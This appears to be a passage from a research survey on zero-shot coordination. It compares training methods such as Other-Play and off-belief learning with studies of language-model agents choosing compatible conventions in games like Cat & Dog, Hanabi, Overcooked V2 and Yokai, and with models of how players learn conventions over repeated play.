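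Agents trained by self-play settle on A or B and get 2, but partners from different runs may get −2. If the training bonus for randomness is large enough, the partner keeps playing A and B about equally often. The gains and losses from choosing either one then cancel out, while C always gives 1, so both agents learn to prefer C. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action.

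Forkel and colleagues prove that, when the bonus exceeds some threshold, an idealised form of training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the method also worked in Hanabi. Making a small bonus five times as large raised two-player agents' cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

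The method can fail when a good policy depends on a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for removing the wall in Cat & Dog to 8 points. Removing it would still earn Alice 2 points if Bob then answered correctly, more than the 1 point for quitting. But with a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes, Bob acts so randomly during training that Alice cannot count on a correct answer, and she learns to quit.

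### Ties that renaming cannot break

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method for designers who share no names for the options. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that this holds only if the best policies under Other-Play are compatible with each other. They state the task as the label-free coordination problem, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen names, trains a pair of agents on it and keeps one of them. The agents from different designers then play the original game together. The goal is to find the training method that gives the highest average score if every designer uses it.

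The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 point if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making their second. Without names for the levers, they have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

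Both plans, repeating or switching after a match, are optimal under Other-Play. Players average 0 in the first round. Half the time they match, which guarantees them a point in the second round, so each plan averages half a point in total. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they miss in the second round after every first-round match, and the average total falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues found that separate Other-Play runs learned both plans.

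The coordination problem can recur with Other-Play, which replaces the original cooperative pairs with the pairs that maximise J_OP, because these may not be exchangeable either. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. The scores of Rank Bot and Color Bot fit that explanation. Both learned with Other-Play, but Other-Play agents average only 4.05 points when paired with Color Bot.

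Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that every designer applies. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to each possible course of play, written in a form that does not depend on names. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this solves the label-free problem, and in two small games it brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

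They also consider the solution unsatisfactory. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary network could also agree on an arbitrary convention, which is what zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. A preference for simplicity might favour repeating over switching, but it can't break every tie. In another of their games, the best plan under Other-Play is for one particular player to change levers after a miss, and nothing in the game makes either player the obvious choice.

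Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers may share general ideas for an algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that nobody can draw this line precisely.

### Agreeing on the method

Even a general idea has to be the same one. The Hanabi scores of Hu and colleagues can serve as the payoffs of a game between two designers, each of whom chooses a training method:

| | Other-Play | Off-belief learning |
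|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 21.77 | 14.46 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 14.46 | 23.76 |

The figure for mixed pairs comes from level-4 agents playing with Rank Bot, so it is only a rough guide. Still, each designer does best by using the same method as the other. Designers who know these scores might all pick off-belief learning because it has the highest one, but agents trained with the randomness bonus have since scored 24.45, so the same reasoning would now lead designers to pick a different method. Designers who use off-belief learning also have to agree on a reference policy and a level.

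A method that makes agents compatible with each other may not make them compatible with other partners. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows conventions published by a community of players. Agents trained with a large randomness bonus scored 24.43 with each other, 11.64 with the human-trained bots and 4.41 with the convention-following bot. Level-4 agents from off-belief learning scored 23.76, 19.70 and 5.19 in the same three pairings. They conclude that high cross-play scores between runs of one method are necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient.

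### Separate implementations

Cross-play studies usually run the same program several times with different random seeds, but real designers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play. They made 22 versions of one training program for the card game Yokai, varying details such as the network type, starting weights and discount factor. They trained each version with eight seeds and dropped the eleven whose agents scored below 5 in self-play.

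Agents from different seeds of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the margin of error, so seeds were a good substitute for separate implementations in this test.

The result covers one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. A single team made all the versions by changing known settings. Independent teams might interpret a published description differently or overlook some of the symmetries, and this test could not detect such disagreements.

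### Locating the conventions

A low cross-play score shows that agents use different conventions, but not what those conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal (October 2026) looked for conventions in individual Hanabi moves in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. Whenever a player plays a card, the visible cards and the literal content of the hints give a probability that the play will fail. If these probabilities predict that 30% of plays will fail but only 5% do, the "convention gap" is 25 percentage points. A large gap suggests that players infer more from hints than their literal content.

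The gap was 1.57 points for level 1 of off-belief learning, as one would expect of agents trained to read hints literally. It rose to 21.68 at level 5 and was 26.16 for people on a site whose community teaches a set of conventions. The gap does not measure skill, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game while these people, whose gap was larger, averaged 18.52.

People and agents differed most when a hint about one card meant the partner should play another. When people played a card right after a colour hint on a different card, the gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level-5 agents. An agent without this convention would probably miss the signal from a human partner, even if it plays well with similar agents.

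Fukushima and Puphal also prevented level-5 agents from making certain plays that depend on conventions. Blocking one kind of play lowered scores only a little, because the agents conveyed the same information in other ways. Blocking several kinds together lowered scores by 1.84 points per game, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. If a designer removes one troublesome convention, others may therefore take its place.

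The measure is a limited test of compatibility because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap, and two agents with equal gaps may use opposite codes.

### Players with different rewards

Both players receive the same reward in all these tests, so the results don't show how an agent would fare with a partner who gains by defecting. The tests also don't cover players who prefer different conventions, a difficulty that Treutlein and colleagues note can arise in other games.

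Other-Play can fail to produce cooperation in the A/B/D game even when a designer pools the two players' rewards during training. Two agents willing to cooperate have to choose between A and B at random, so they earn 3 points in total on average. A defector and its victim also earn 3 in total, so Other-Play does not favor the willing pair. Once each player receives its own reward again, the incentive to defect returns.

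A designer could use these training methods to train the cooperative policies that a conditional cooperator such as CCC needs. If cross-play scores were as close to self-play scores as they are in the best Hanabi results, CCC's estimate of the reward from playing with a cooperator would also be accurate for partners from other training runs. Hanabi is unsuitable for testing this combination because no player gains by defecting. Hu and colleagues left for future work the extension of off-belief learning to games in which players have different rewards.

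## Do language-model agents pick compatible conventions?

Other-Play and off-belief learning ignore the names of a game's options. Language models read the rules in words and have learned from much of the same text, so they might find focal points that other agents cannot. Two November 2026 studies from the same Oxford research group reach very different conclusions. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models coordinate badly even in tiny games, while Chirra and colleagues found that, on two difficult benchmarks, newer models can write programs that work with unfamiliar partners better than any earlier method.

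### Two codes for one light bulb

Hayler and colleagues tested nine small games, most of which isolate one difficulty, such as falling back on a safe option or deciding who goes first. They used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the moves so far, then picks its next move. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program that plays both roles. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and asked the models to aim for a high score in it.

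In Cat & Dog, either light code earns 10 points if the players share it, and removing the wall secures 5. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob shares her code with probability q. If Bob always guesses, using the light earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4.

In the failed episode between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini recognised in its written reasoning that neither code was better and that 5 points were safe. It still tried for 10, arguing that an action usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning and so means "dog".

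The code agents had the same trouble:

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

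The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its figures are rough. Still, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each seem to have settled on one code, while the other three models changed codes from one program to the next. Many programs used a lit bulb for the cat because they put cat before dog and on before off. Others used an unlit bulb for the cat because they treated off and on as 0 and 1. The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

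Among the text agents, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. As Alice, Grok turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, did the same. The much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall.

### Wording and reasoning effort

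Changes of wording affected how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light. Qwen3-14B quit for 1 point more often when they translated the game into German.

Models were also told that the partner was a copy of themselves. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could use this to earn 10 points every time. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals.

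More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a convention that did not exist. Three newer models removed the wall more often at high effort, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
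| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more capable model than GPT-5.2, yet it took the safe option far less often.

### Names as focal points

Names can also help models coordinate. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player sees card 1 or card 2 and can signal it with action A or C. Either code can earn 10 points if both players use it, while playing B guarantees 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points when paired, because nearly all of them followed alphabetical order, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. Players trained with a method that ignores names would score only 8.

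In the original version of the game, only the reverse code earns 10 points every time. Pairs of different models averaged 6.48 points because some programs followed alphabetical order and others followed the payoffs. In a game where one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff. A focal point in the names therefore helps only if the players agree on whether to prioritize names or payoffs.

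Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has m possible answers. If m_j of n respondents choose answer j, the probability that two random respondents agree is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Multiplying CI by the number of options, m, gives a score of about 1 for random choices. In Schelling's heads-or-tails test, CI is 0.75 and m is 2, so the score is 1.5.

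The models agreed with each other more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose central options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural associations.

More reasoning didn't help here either. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first answer in a randomly ordered list. Asking for the answer most salient to people had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant answer raised agreement to the human level or above. The models apparently contained the relevant knowledge but didn't use it without being asked to.

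### A shared statement of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that designers give their agents the same short text, a "coordination-friendly definition". Their hand-written version, which doesn't mention any particular game, rules out any policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether an equivalent code could replace its own, and whether two similar players could swap the roles it assigns them.

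With this definition in the prompt, two copies of GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall in every game of Cat & Dog and scored 5. The researchers also tested all 16 pairings of four models as Alice and Bob. The pairs averaged 3.3 points without help, 4.3 with worked examples of good coordination in three other games, and exactly 5 with the definition. With only five games per pairing, the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but only the definition worked for every pair.

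For code agents, the definition raised the average score between different models in Cat & Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but it made little difference in most other games.

The researchers then had language models search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the definition's text, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for two of the games. A critic model revised each program to comply with the proposed definition, and programs from separate runs then played each other. A definition stayed in the search unless another did at least as well in both games and better in one.

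The search produced one sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written text. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those "good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale". It helped Grok's text agents more than the hand-written version did, although the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved scores between different models, but not between separate programs written by the same model.

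Such definitions can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, players can establish a code early and use it for the rest of the game. Without the hand-written definition, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the definition, both pairs paid for the safe option in every round and scored 50.

In another of the nine games, two players cross a fragile bridge that breaks if both stay on it too long. With the definition, Grok's agents no longer broke the bridge, but each often waited for the other to go first. The share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%.

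### Programs that models test and revise

Chirra and colleagues gave models more time and better tools, with up to two hours in a standard coding environment where each model could write a program, run it against itself and revise it. They asked for a program that would score well with independently written partners, which the model never saw. Each model wrote six programs, starting afresh each time from differently worded instructions. The finished programs then played without help from the model.

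One benchmark was the simulated kitchen Overcooked V2, where some players can't see which dish the customer wants. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six layouts pose three kinds of problem. In "demo cook" layouts, an informed player can show its partner the recipe by starting the dish. In "grounded" layouts, a player can press a button that displays the recipe. In "test-time" layouts, the players have to work out signals during the game, using delivery results as feedback.

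The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model. The middle column shows the best cross-play score among the other training methods that Chirra and colleagues compared.

| Layout | Standard self-play | Best other method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
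| Demo cook wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In Test-time simple, agents trained by ordinary self-play lose 81 points when paired with unfamiliar partners because they keep delivering the wrong dishes. Claude Fable 5.1's programs score almost the same with unfamiliar partners as with their own.

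The programs achieve this partly by adapting their codes during the game. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the informed player puts a marker on a counter, watches which ingredient the cook adds, and reuses the markers that worked. One of Fable's programs tries a new arrangement of markers if the pot stays empty for 20 steps. Two such programs can start with different codes and still cooperate later in the game.

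The other benchmark was Yokai, a game in which players look at hidden cards and try to group them by colour. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with an earlier best of 4.8. When players had to remember the cards themselves, Fable's programs scored 6.9, while Other-Play scored at most 0.3. People averaged 5.7 in this version, though over only 25 games.

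Programs written by different models also worked together. In all the Overcooked V2 and Yokai versions tested, these pairs beat the best earlier score for pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method. Some pairs still scored lower than the programs did with their own partners. The best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

To check whether the models had remembered solutions from their training data, Chirra and colleagues quizzed them about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and no model could draw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new layouts. On one, Pipeline Cook, Astra's programs scored 81 with their own partners and 77 with partners from separate runs, while agents trained by self-play scored 80 and 36. Remembered solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but general knowledge from training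 may still have helped.

### Conventions in plain language

People who play Hanabi often agree on the meaning of hints before they start. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the beginners' conventions that their convention-following bot uses, and then tested the programs in the same three pairings as the off-belief agents:

| Method | Separate runs | Human-trained bots | Convention-following bot |
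|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions supplied | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no conventions supplied | 13.19 | 4.88 | 1.80 |
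| GPT-5.6 Luna, conventions supplied | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The convention-following bot scores 21.05 with itself, and Fable's programs score nearly as high with it once they have the text of the conventions. But the text doesn't reliably help with partners who follow other habits. Fable's score with the human-trained bots was slightly lower with the conventions than without them.

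A model must also be able to turn the conventions into a working program. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, went from 13.19 to 0.93 between separate runs after receiving the conventions. Even the strongest models answered 69% to 75% of worked examples correctly in a separate quiz about them.

When programs from separate runs were paired, the coding agents' programs scored lower than agents trained with off-belief learning, perhaps because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game implies about hidden cards. The researchers therefore trained a neural network by self-play with the randomness bonus, and penalized it for giving low probability to the moves of the coding agent's program. The network learned the conventions from the program and the finer points of play from practice. It did better with both kinds of bot than any other method tested, and nearly as well as the best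 methods when networks from separate runs were paired.

### What might explain the disagreement

Model generation can't fully explain why the two studies got different results. Hayler and colleagues mostly tested models from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Chirra and colleagues got their best results with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. However, both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the arbitrary light signal in about nine out of ten games as a text agent in Cat & Dog, even at high effort, but as a coding agent in Test-time simple, it wrote programs that scored 155 across separate runs.

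Chirra and colleagues also measured how much repeated testing contributes. They compared a program written in a single response with the first program a model submitted when it had coding tools, and with the final program after testing and revision. The cross-play scores in Test-time simple were:

| Stage | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 26 | 69 | 119 |
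| First program with tools | −6 | 101 | 153 |
| Final program | 8 | 155 | 155 |

Across three models and ten games, the final program did better than the first in all 30 comparisons and better than the single response in 25. GPT-6 Astra's single responses already beat the strongest earlier training method in nine of the ten games. More capable models and repeated testing both seem to improve performance.

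Testing a program against itself can reveal general incompetence but not an arbitrary convention, so it is less clear why such tests should improve play with strangers. Some models also ran other tests. Fable, for example, wrote alternative partners to try its programs against. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead of good cross-play, stronger models scored higher with their own partners but showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The stated goal doesn't explain the difference between the studies, however, because the prompts in both asked for good cross-play.

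The type of game may explain more. Cat & Dog allows one signal and one guess, so players can't recover from a mismatch. In Overcooked V2, players can see how their partner responds and try again, and in some layouts they can press a button whose meaning they don't have to agree on. But the chance to try again wasn't enough for the older models. In the ten-round version of Cat & Dog, where always taking the safe option earns 50, their programs averaged 76 when paired with other programs by the same model and only 25 when paired with programs by other models.

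Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games, and neither study let GPT-5.2 test and revise programs for Overcooked V2. The "strangers" were also not fully independent, because six programs by one model come from the same training, and models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same texts. Designers who use other kinds of systems might not share these habits.

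### Different roles and conflicting interests

All the games in the two Oxford studies give both players the same reward. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a wider range of games, including Battle of the Sexes. Two copies of a model each made one choice without communicating. The researchers scaled the results so that 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. For the Bach or Stravinsky payoffs, 0 is the equilibrium where each player expects 1.2 points.

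Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. Smaller open models did well in games that required the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 in games that required different ones. Two copies that reason alike tend to choose alike, which helps in a matching game but hurts when one player has to go first and the other has to wait.

In Battle of the Sexes, some of the smaller models scored far below the equilibrium. Google's Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which is consistent with each copy choosing its own preferred option.

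Every prompt in this study told the model that its partner was a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether that information helped. In Cat & Dog, being told this made coordination worse.

Coordination was also harder in larger groups, though only open models were tested in them. In team games with four to six agents, Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13 when the teams had to make similar choices between two actions and −0.12 when there were three actions.

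Aharon and colleagues studied conflicting interests with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players divide disks of different values on a board. Each player separately assigns every disk to one of the two. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The positions of the disks suggest a focal rule of giving each disk to the nearer player.

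The researchers paired two GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of students. The larger model played much like an agent programmed to follow the focal rule. Both models averaged about 28.5 points, but the larger model's human partners averaged 32.0 and the smaller model's averaged 18.8. When the larger model was prompted to be greedy, its own average fell to 27.3.

Unlike the Bargaining Table, some conflicts offer no compromise that both players can see. A model's willingness to cooperate may also be a poor predictor of how much it will demand. In the repeated games Affonso studied, models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not ask for less when they bargained.

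## Can players learn a shared convention from each other?

Players who mismatch in their first round can still find a convention if they meet again and can see what the other did. The simplest method is to choose at random until their choices match, then repeat the choice that worked. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies the best strategies for repeated matching games between players with the same preferences. In its examples, players use precedents as focal points, because an option that has worked once stands out from the rest.

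With m equally good options, random choices match with probability 1/m in each round, so the players fail m − 1 times on average before their first match. They fail once on average with two options and nine times with ten.

The players can do much better by using the history of play. After a mismatch, two options differ from the others because somebody has just tried them. If each player now picks at random between its own last choice and its partner's, they match half the time, and they expect one further failure however many options the game has. The first round fails with probability 1 − 1/m, so the expected number of failures is

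(1 − 1/m) × (1 + 1) = 2(1 − 1/m).

| Options | Failures when guessing among all options | Failures when guessing between the two just tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.98 |

With three options, players can coordinate even faster. A mismatch uses up two of them, so if both players then choose the remaining one, they match by the second round, and the expected number of failures falls to 2/3. With five options, a mismatch leaves three untried, and the players can apply the three-option rule to those. They then expect 4/5 × (1 + 2/3) = 1.33 failures.

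Speed matters most when the players meet only a few times. In the A/B/D game with ten ways to cooperate, a match gives each player 3 points, a mismatch 0 and mutual defection 1. Two willing players who keep guessing among all ten options need eight rounds before their expected total passes that of two defectors. If they guess only between the two options they just tried, they are ahead after three rounds, but neither method helps in a single encounter.

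### What counts as repeating

Both methods assume that players who match once will keep matching. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that nothing in the game guarantees this. With two options, one player may repeat its choice after a match while the other switches. This later happened with separately trained agents in Treutlein and colleagues' two-lever game.

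The objection doesn't apply when there are three options and the players have no shared names for them. After a match, the other two options look alike to the players, so they can't switch together without guessing. Repeating their choices is the only plan that is certain to keep them matched. Goyal and Janssen note that there is again more than one best plan with four options, or with six or more.

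Even repeating an earlier choice can be ambiguous. Suppose two people pass each other in a corridor with windows along one side, and both keep left. On the way back, one keeps left again. The other remembers having walked along the wall and walks there again. They collide, although each repeated the earlier choice as they understood it. Goyal and Janssen make this point with two invented languages in which the words for the options swap meanings at a certain date.

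Goyal and Janssen raise a related objection to a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, who studied players that start with beliefs about each other's strategy for the whole repeated game and update them by the rules of probability. Such players eventually predict each other correctly if each gave the other's actual strategy some positive probability at the start. Without that condition, learning can fail forever. For example, suppose player 2 always plays B, but player 1 is certain that player 2 will eventually switch to A permanently, and in every round thinks it more likely than not that the switch has happened. Player 1 then plays A in every round, however many times player 2 has played B. Goyal and Janssen argue that, because players could follow infinitely many strategies, beliefs that happen to include the right one already reflect a convention.

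They claim that rationality alone does not explain how well people coordinate in practice, because the players also need some shared background. This is less discouraging for designers than it sounds, because they could agree on one short rule, "repeat what worked", for many games, whereas a convention such as "a lit bulb means cat" serves only one.

### Many places to coordinate

A game with many steps can contain many matching problems. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) considers agents that share their rewards, and breaks such games down so that the agents can learn a convention separately in each state. This keeps each problem small, but the failures add up. If twenty states each offer two equally good ways to act together, the agents will fail twenty times on average before they have a convention for every state. They would fail only once on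 average if they could apply the first convention to the other nineteen states.

Agents can also stay away from states where they have no convention yet. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, adds the progress of coordination to the description of the state, so an agent can plan with it. Suppose two agents can enter a two-option matching game that pays 1 point per round for a match, or stay outside and earn a safe s points per round. With discount factor γ, choosing at random until they match is worth

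1/((1 − γ)(2 − γ)),

so they should enter if s is below 1/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.5 the limit is 0.67 points, and for γ = 0.9 it is 0.91. Patient agents accept early failures that impatient ones would avoid. Once they have a convention, entering is worth a full point per round.

### Learning while the partner may defect

In a social dilemma, a player has to tolerate mismatches without tolerating defection. Suppose both players of the repeated A/B/D game choose A or B at random until they match, repeat the match, and switch to D forever if the partner ever plays D. Before the first match, the value V of this strategy satisfies

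V = ½ × 3/(1 − γ) + ½ × γV, so V = 3/((1 − γ)(2 − γ)).

A player who defects during the search gets 4 points immediately and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Continuing to search is better only if γ is at least about 0.61. Once the players have matched, continuing to cooperate requires only that γ be at least 1/3, as with an ordinary grim trigger. Players with γ between these two values could therefore keep a convention if they had one, but would defect instead of searching for it.

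This strategy also requires a player to tell a mismatch from a defection. In the table, B and D are separate moves, but in a game with many steps, a player has to infer its partner's intent from a series of small movements.

The 2016 paper *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* models this inference in games played on a grid. Each player moves a coloured circle towards a goal of the same colour, earning 10 points for reaching it and losing 1 for each attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player reaches their goal, so both earn the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn. The two players can't occupy the same square.

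To cooperate, each player imagines a single group agent that controls both circles and maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the players' own rewards and w is the weight the group gives to player 1. Each player then carries out its own part of the group's plan. If one plan is clearly best, the two parts fit together. If several are equally good, the players may act on different ones, and the model has two ways to learn from earlier rounds.

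The first concerns plans that favour different players. In one game, one player has to walk around the other and earns 7 points, while the one who waits earns 9. When the weight w is ½, the group agent is indifferent about who walks. After each round, both players infer the weight that best explains what they did. If player 1 took the long way round, both conclude that the group favours player 2, and player 1 becomes more likely to walk again. A player who holds out early can gain a lasting advantage, which raises the question of fairness.

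Weights don't help players choose between plans that are equally good for both of them, such as circling clockwise or anticlockwise. In these cases, the model counts how often each joint action has occurred and adds a bonus for frequent ones, so if the players happen to match in one round, they are more likely to match the same way in the next. Unlike the inferred weights, these bonuses don't carry over to new games.

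The model also has a competitive mode, in which a player pursues its own reward and expects its partner to head straight for its own goal. After each round, the player compares how probable the partner's moves were under each mode, and can then reciprocate. Both players reaching their goals is stronger evidence of cooperation in a social dilemma, where only cooperation explains it, than in a coordination game, where a competitive partner may just have been lucky.

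### How well the model predicts people

The experiment in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* used two coordination games and two social dilemmas, with about 50 pairs of people for each. Every pair played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The model saw a pair's earlier rounds and predicted whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. The table gives the correlation, across pairs, between the predicted and the actual share of rounds in which both did:

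| Game | Full model | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

In every game, some pairs settled on a cooperative plan, though this happened more often in the coordination games. The cut-down models do worst in the dilemmas, where people have to decide whether to cooperate at all. This supports the idea of two levels, but it is weaker evidence for the particular learning rules. Pairs tend to continue as they began, so a much simpler rule, which predicts that each pair will do what it did last time, might also correlate well with the data. The paper compares the model only with its two halves.

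Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, included such simple rules in a test of a similar idea. Two people repeatedly decide whether to press a button. In the first experiment the average payoffs were:

| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **Don't press** | 3, 7 | 1, 1 |

The two players' combined payoff is highest if exactly one of them presses, and each prefers to be the one who does. One player is red and the other blue, and before each round both see the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They can each press when the die shows their own colour, or each press when it shows the other's, which works equally well. They can also ignore the die and take turns. Each plan works only if both players follow it.

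The model assumes that people keep several such tacit agreements in mind and look for the one their partner is following. It counts how often the partner has pressed on each colour and on odd and even rounds, and predicts that a player will hold back on the colours or rounds where the partner tends to press.

Among 118 people who played 30 rounds each, the agreement model predicted 67.0% of choices correctly. This is modestly better than the 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, which just favours actions that have been rewarded. By one standard measure of fit, the agreement model best described 36 people and reinforcement learning 30. By another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, the counts were 24 and 30. People seem to differ in how they learn, and many may not be looking for an agreement.

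### Joining a group that has a convention

Learning a convention is easier if only one side has to adapt. A driver who moves to a new country, for example, switches to the side of the road that everyone there already uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, train an agent for this situation. The agent can practise in a simulator and has a few observations of the group it will join, each recording a state and the action someone took in it.

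Neither source of information is enough alone. Self-play produces competent drivers who may keep to the wrong side, while a few observations are too little to learn driving by imitation. But they may be enough to tell which of two competent ways of driving the group uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore train the agents to maximise

expected reward in self-play + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum covers the observed pairs of states s and actions a. The second term is higher when the policy π gives the observed actions a high probability, and λ sets how much this counts.

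Lerer and Peysakhovich first analyse a simpler procedure in which two players take turns switching to a best response. Forcing the players to copy the observed actions throughout can create false conventions. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent has to play A, the other four can settle on B, even though the fifth would join them if it were free to switch. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this by using the observations only to set the starting point. They prove that this never makes the group's convention harder to reach and that some observations make it easier. The proof assumes that a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it.

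In one experiment, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, and separate runs of self-play settled on driving on different sides of the road. With few observations per agent, the combined method learned the correct side and scored nearly as well as agents trained together, while imitation alone did not. The combined method also worked in a game of navigation and communication and in a many-step Stag Hunt, where it found a convention that self-play alone very rarely reaches.

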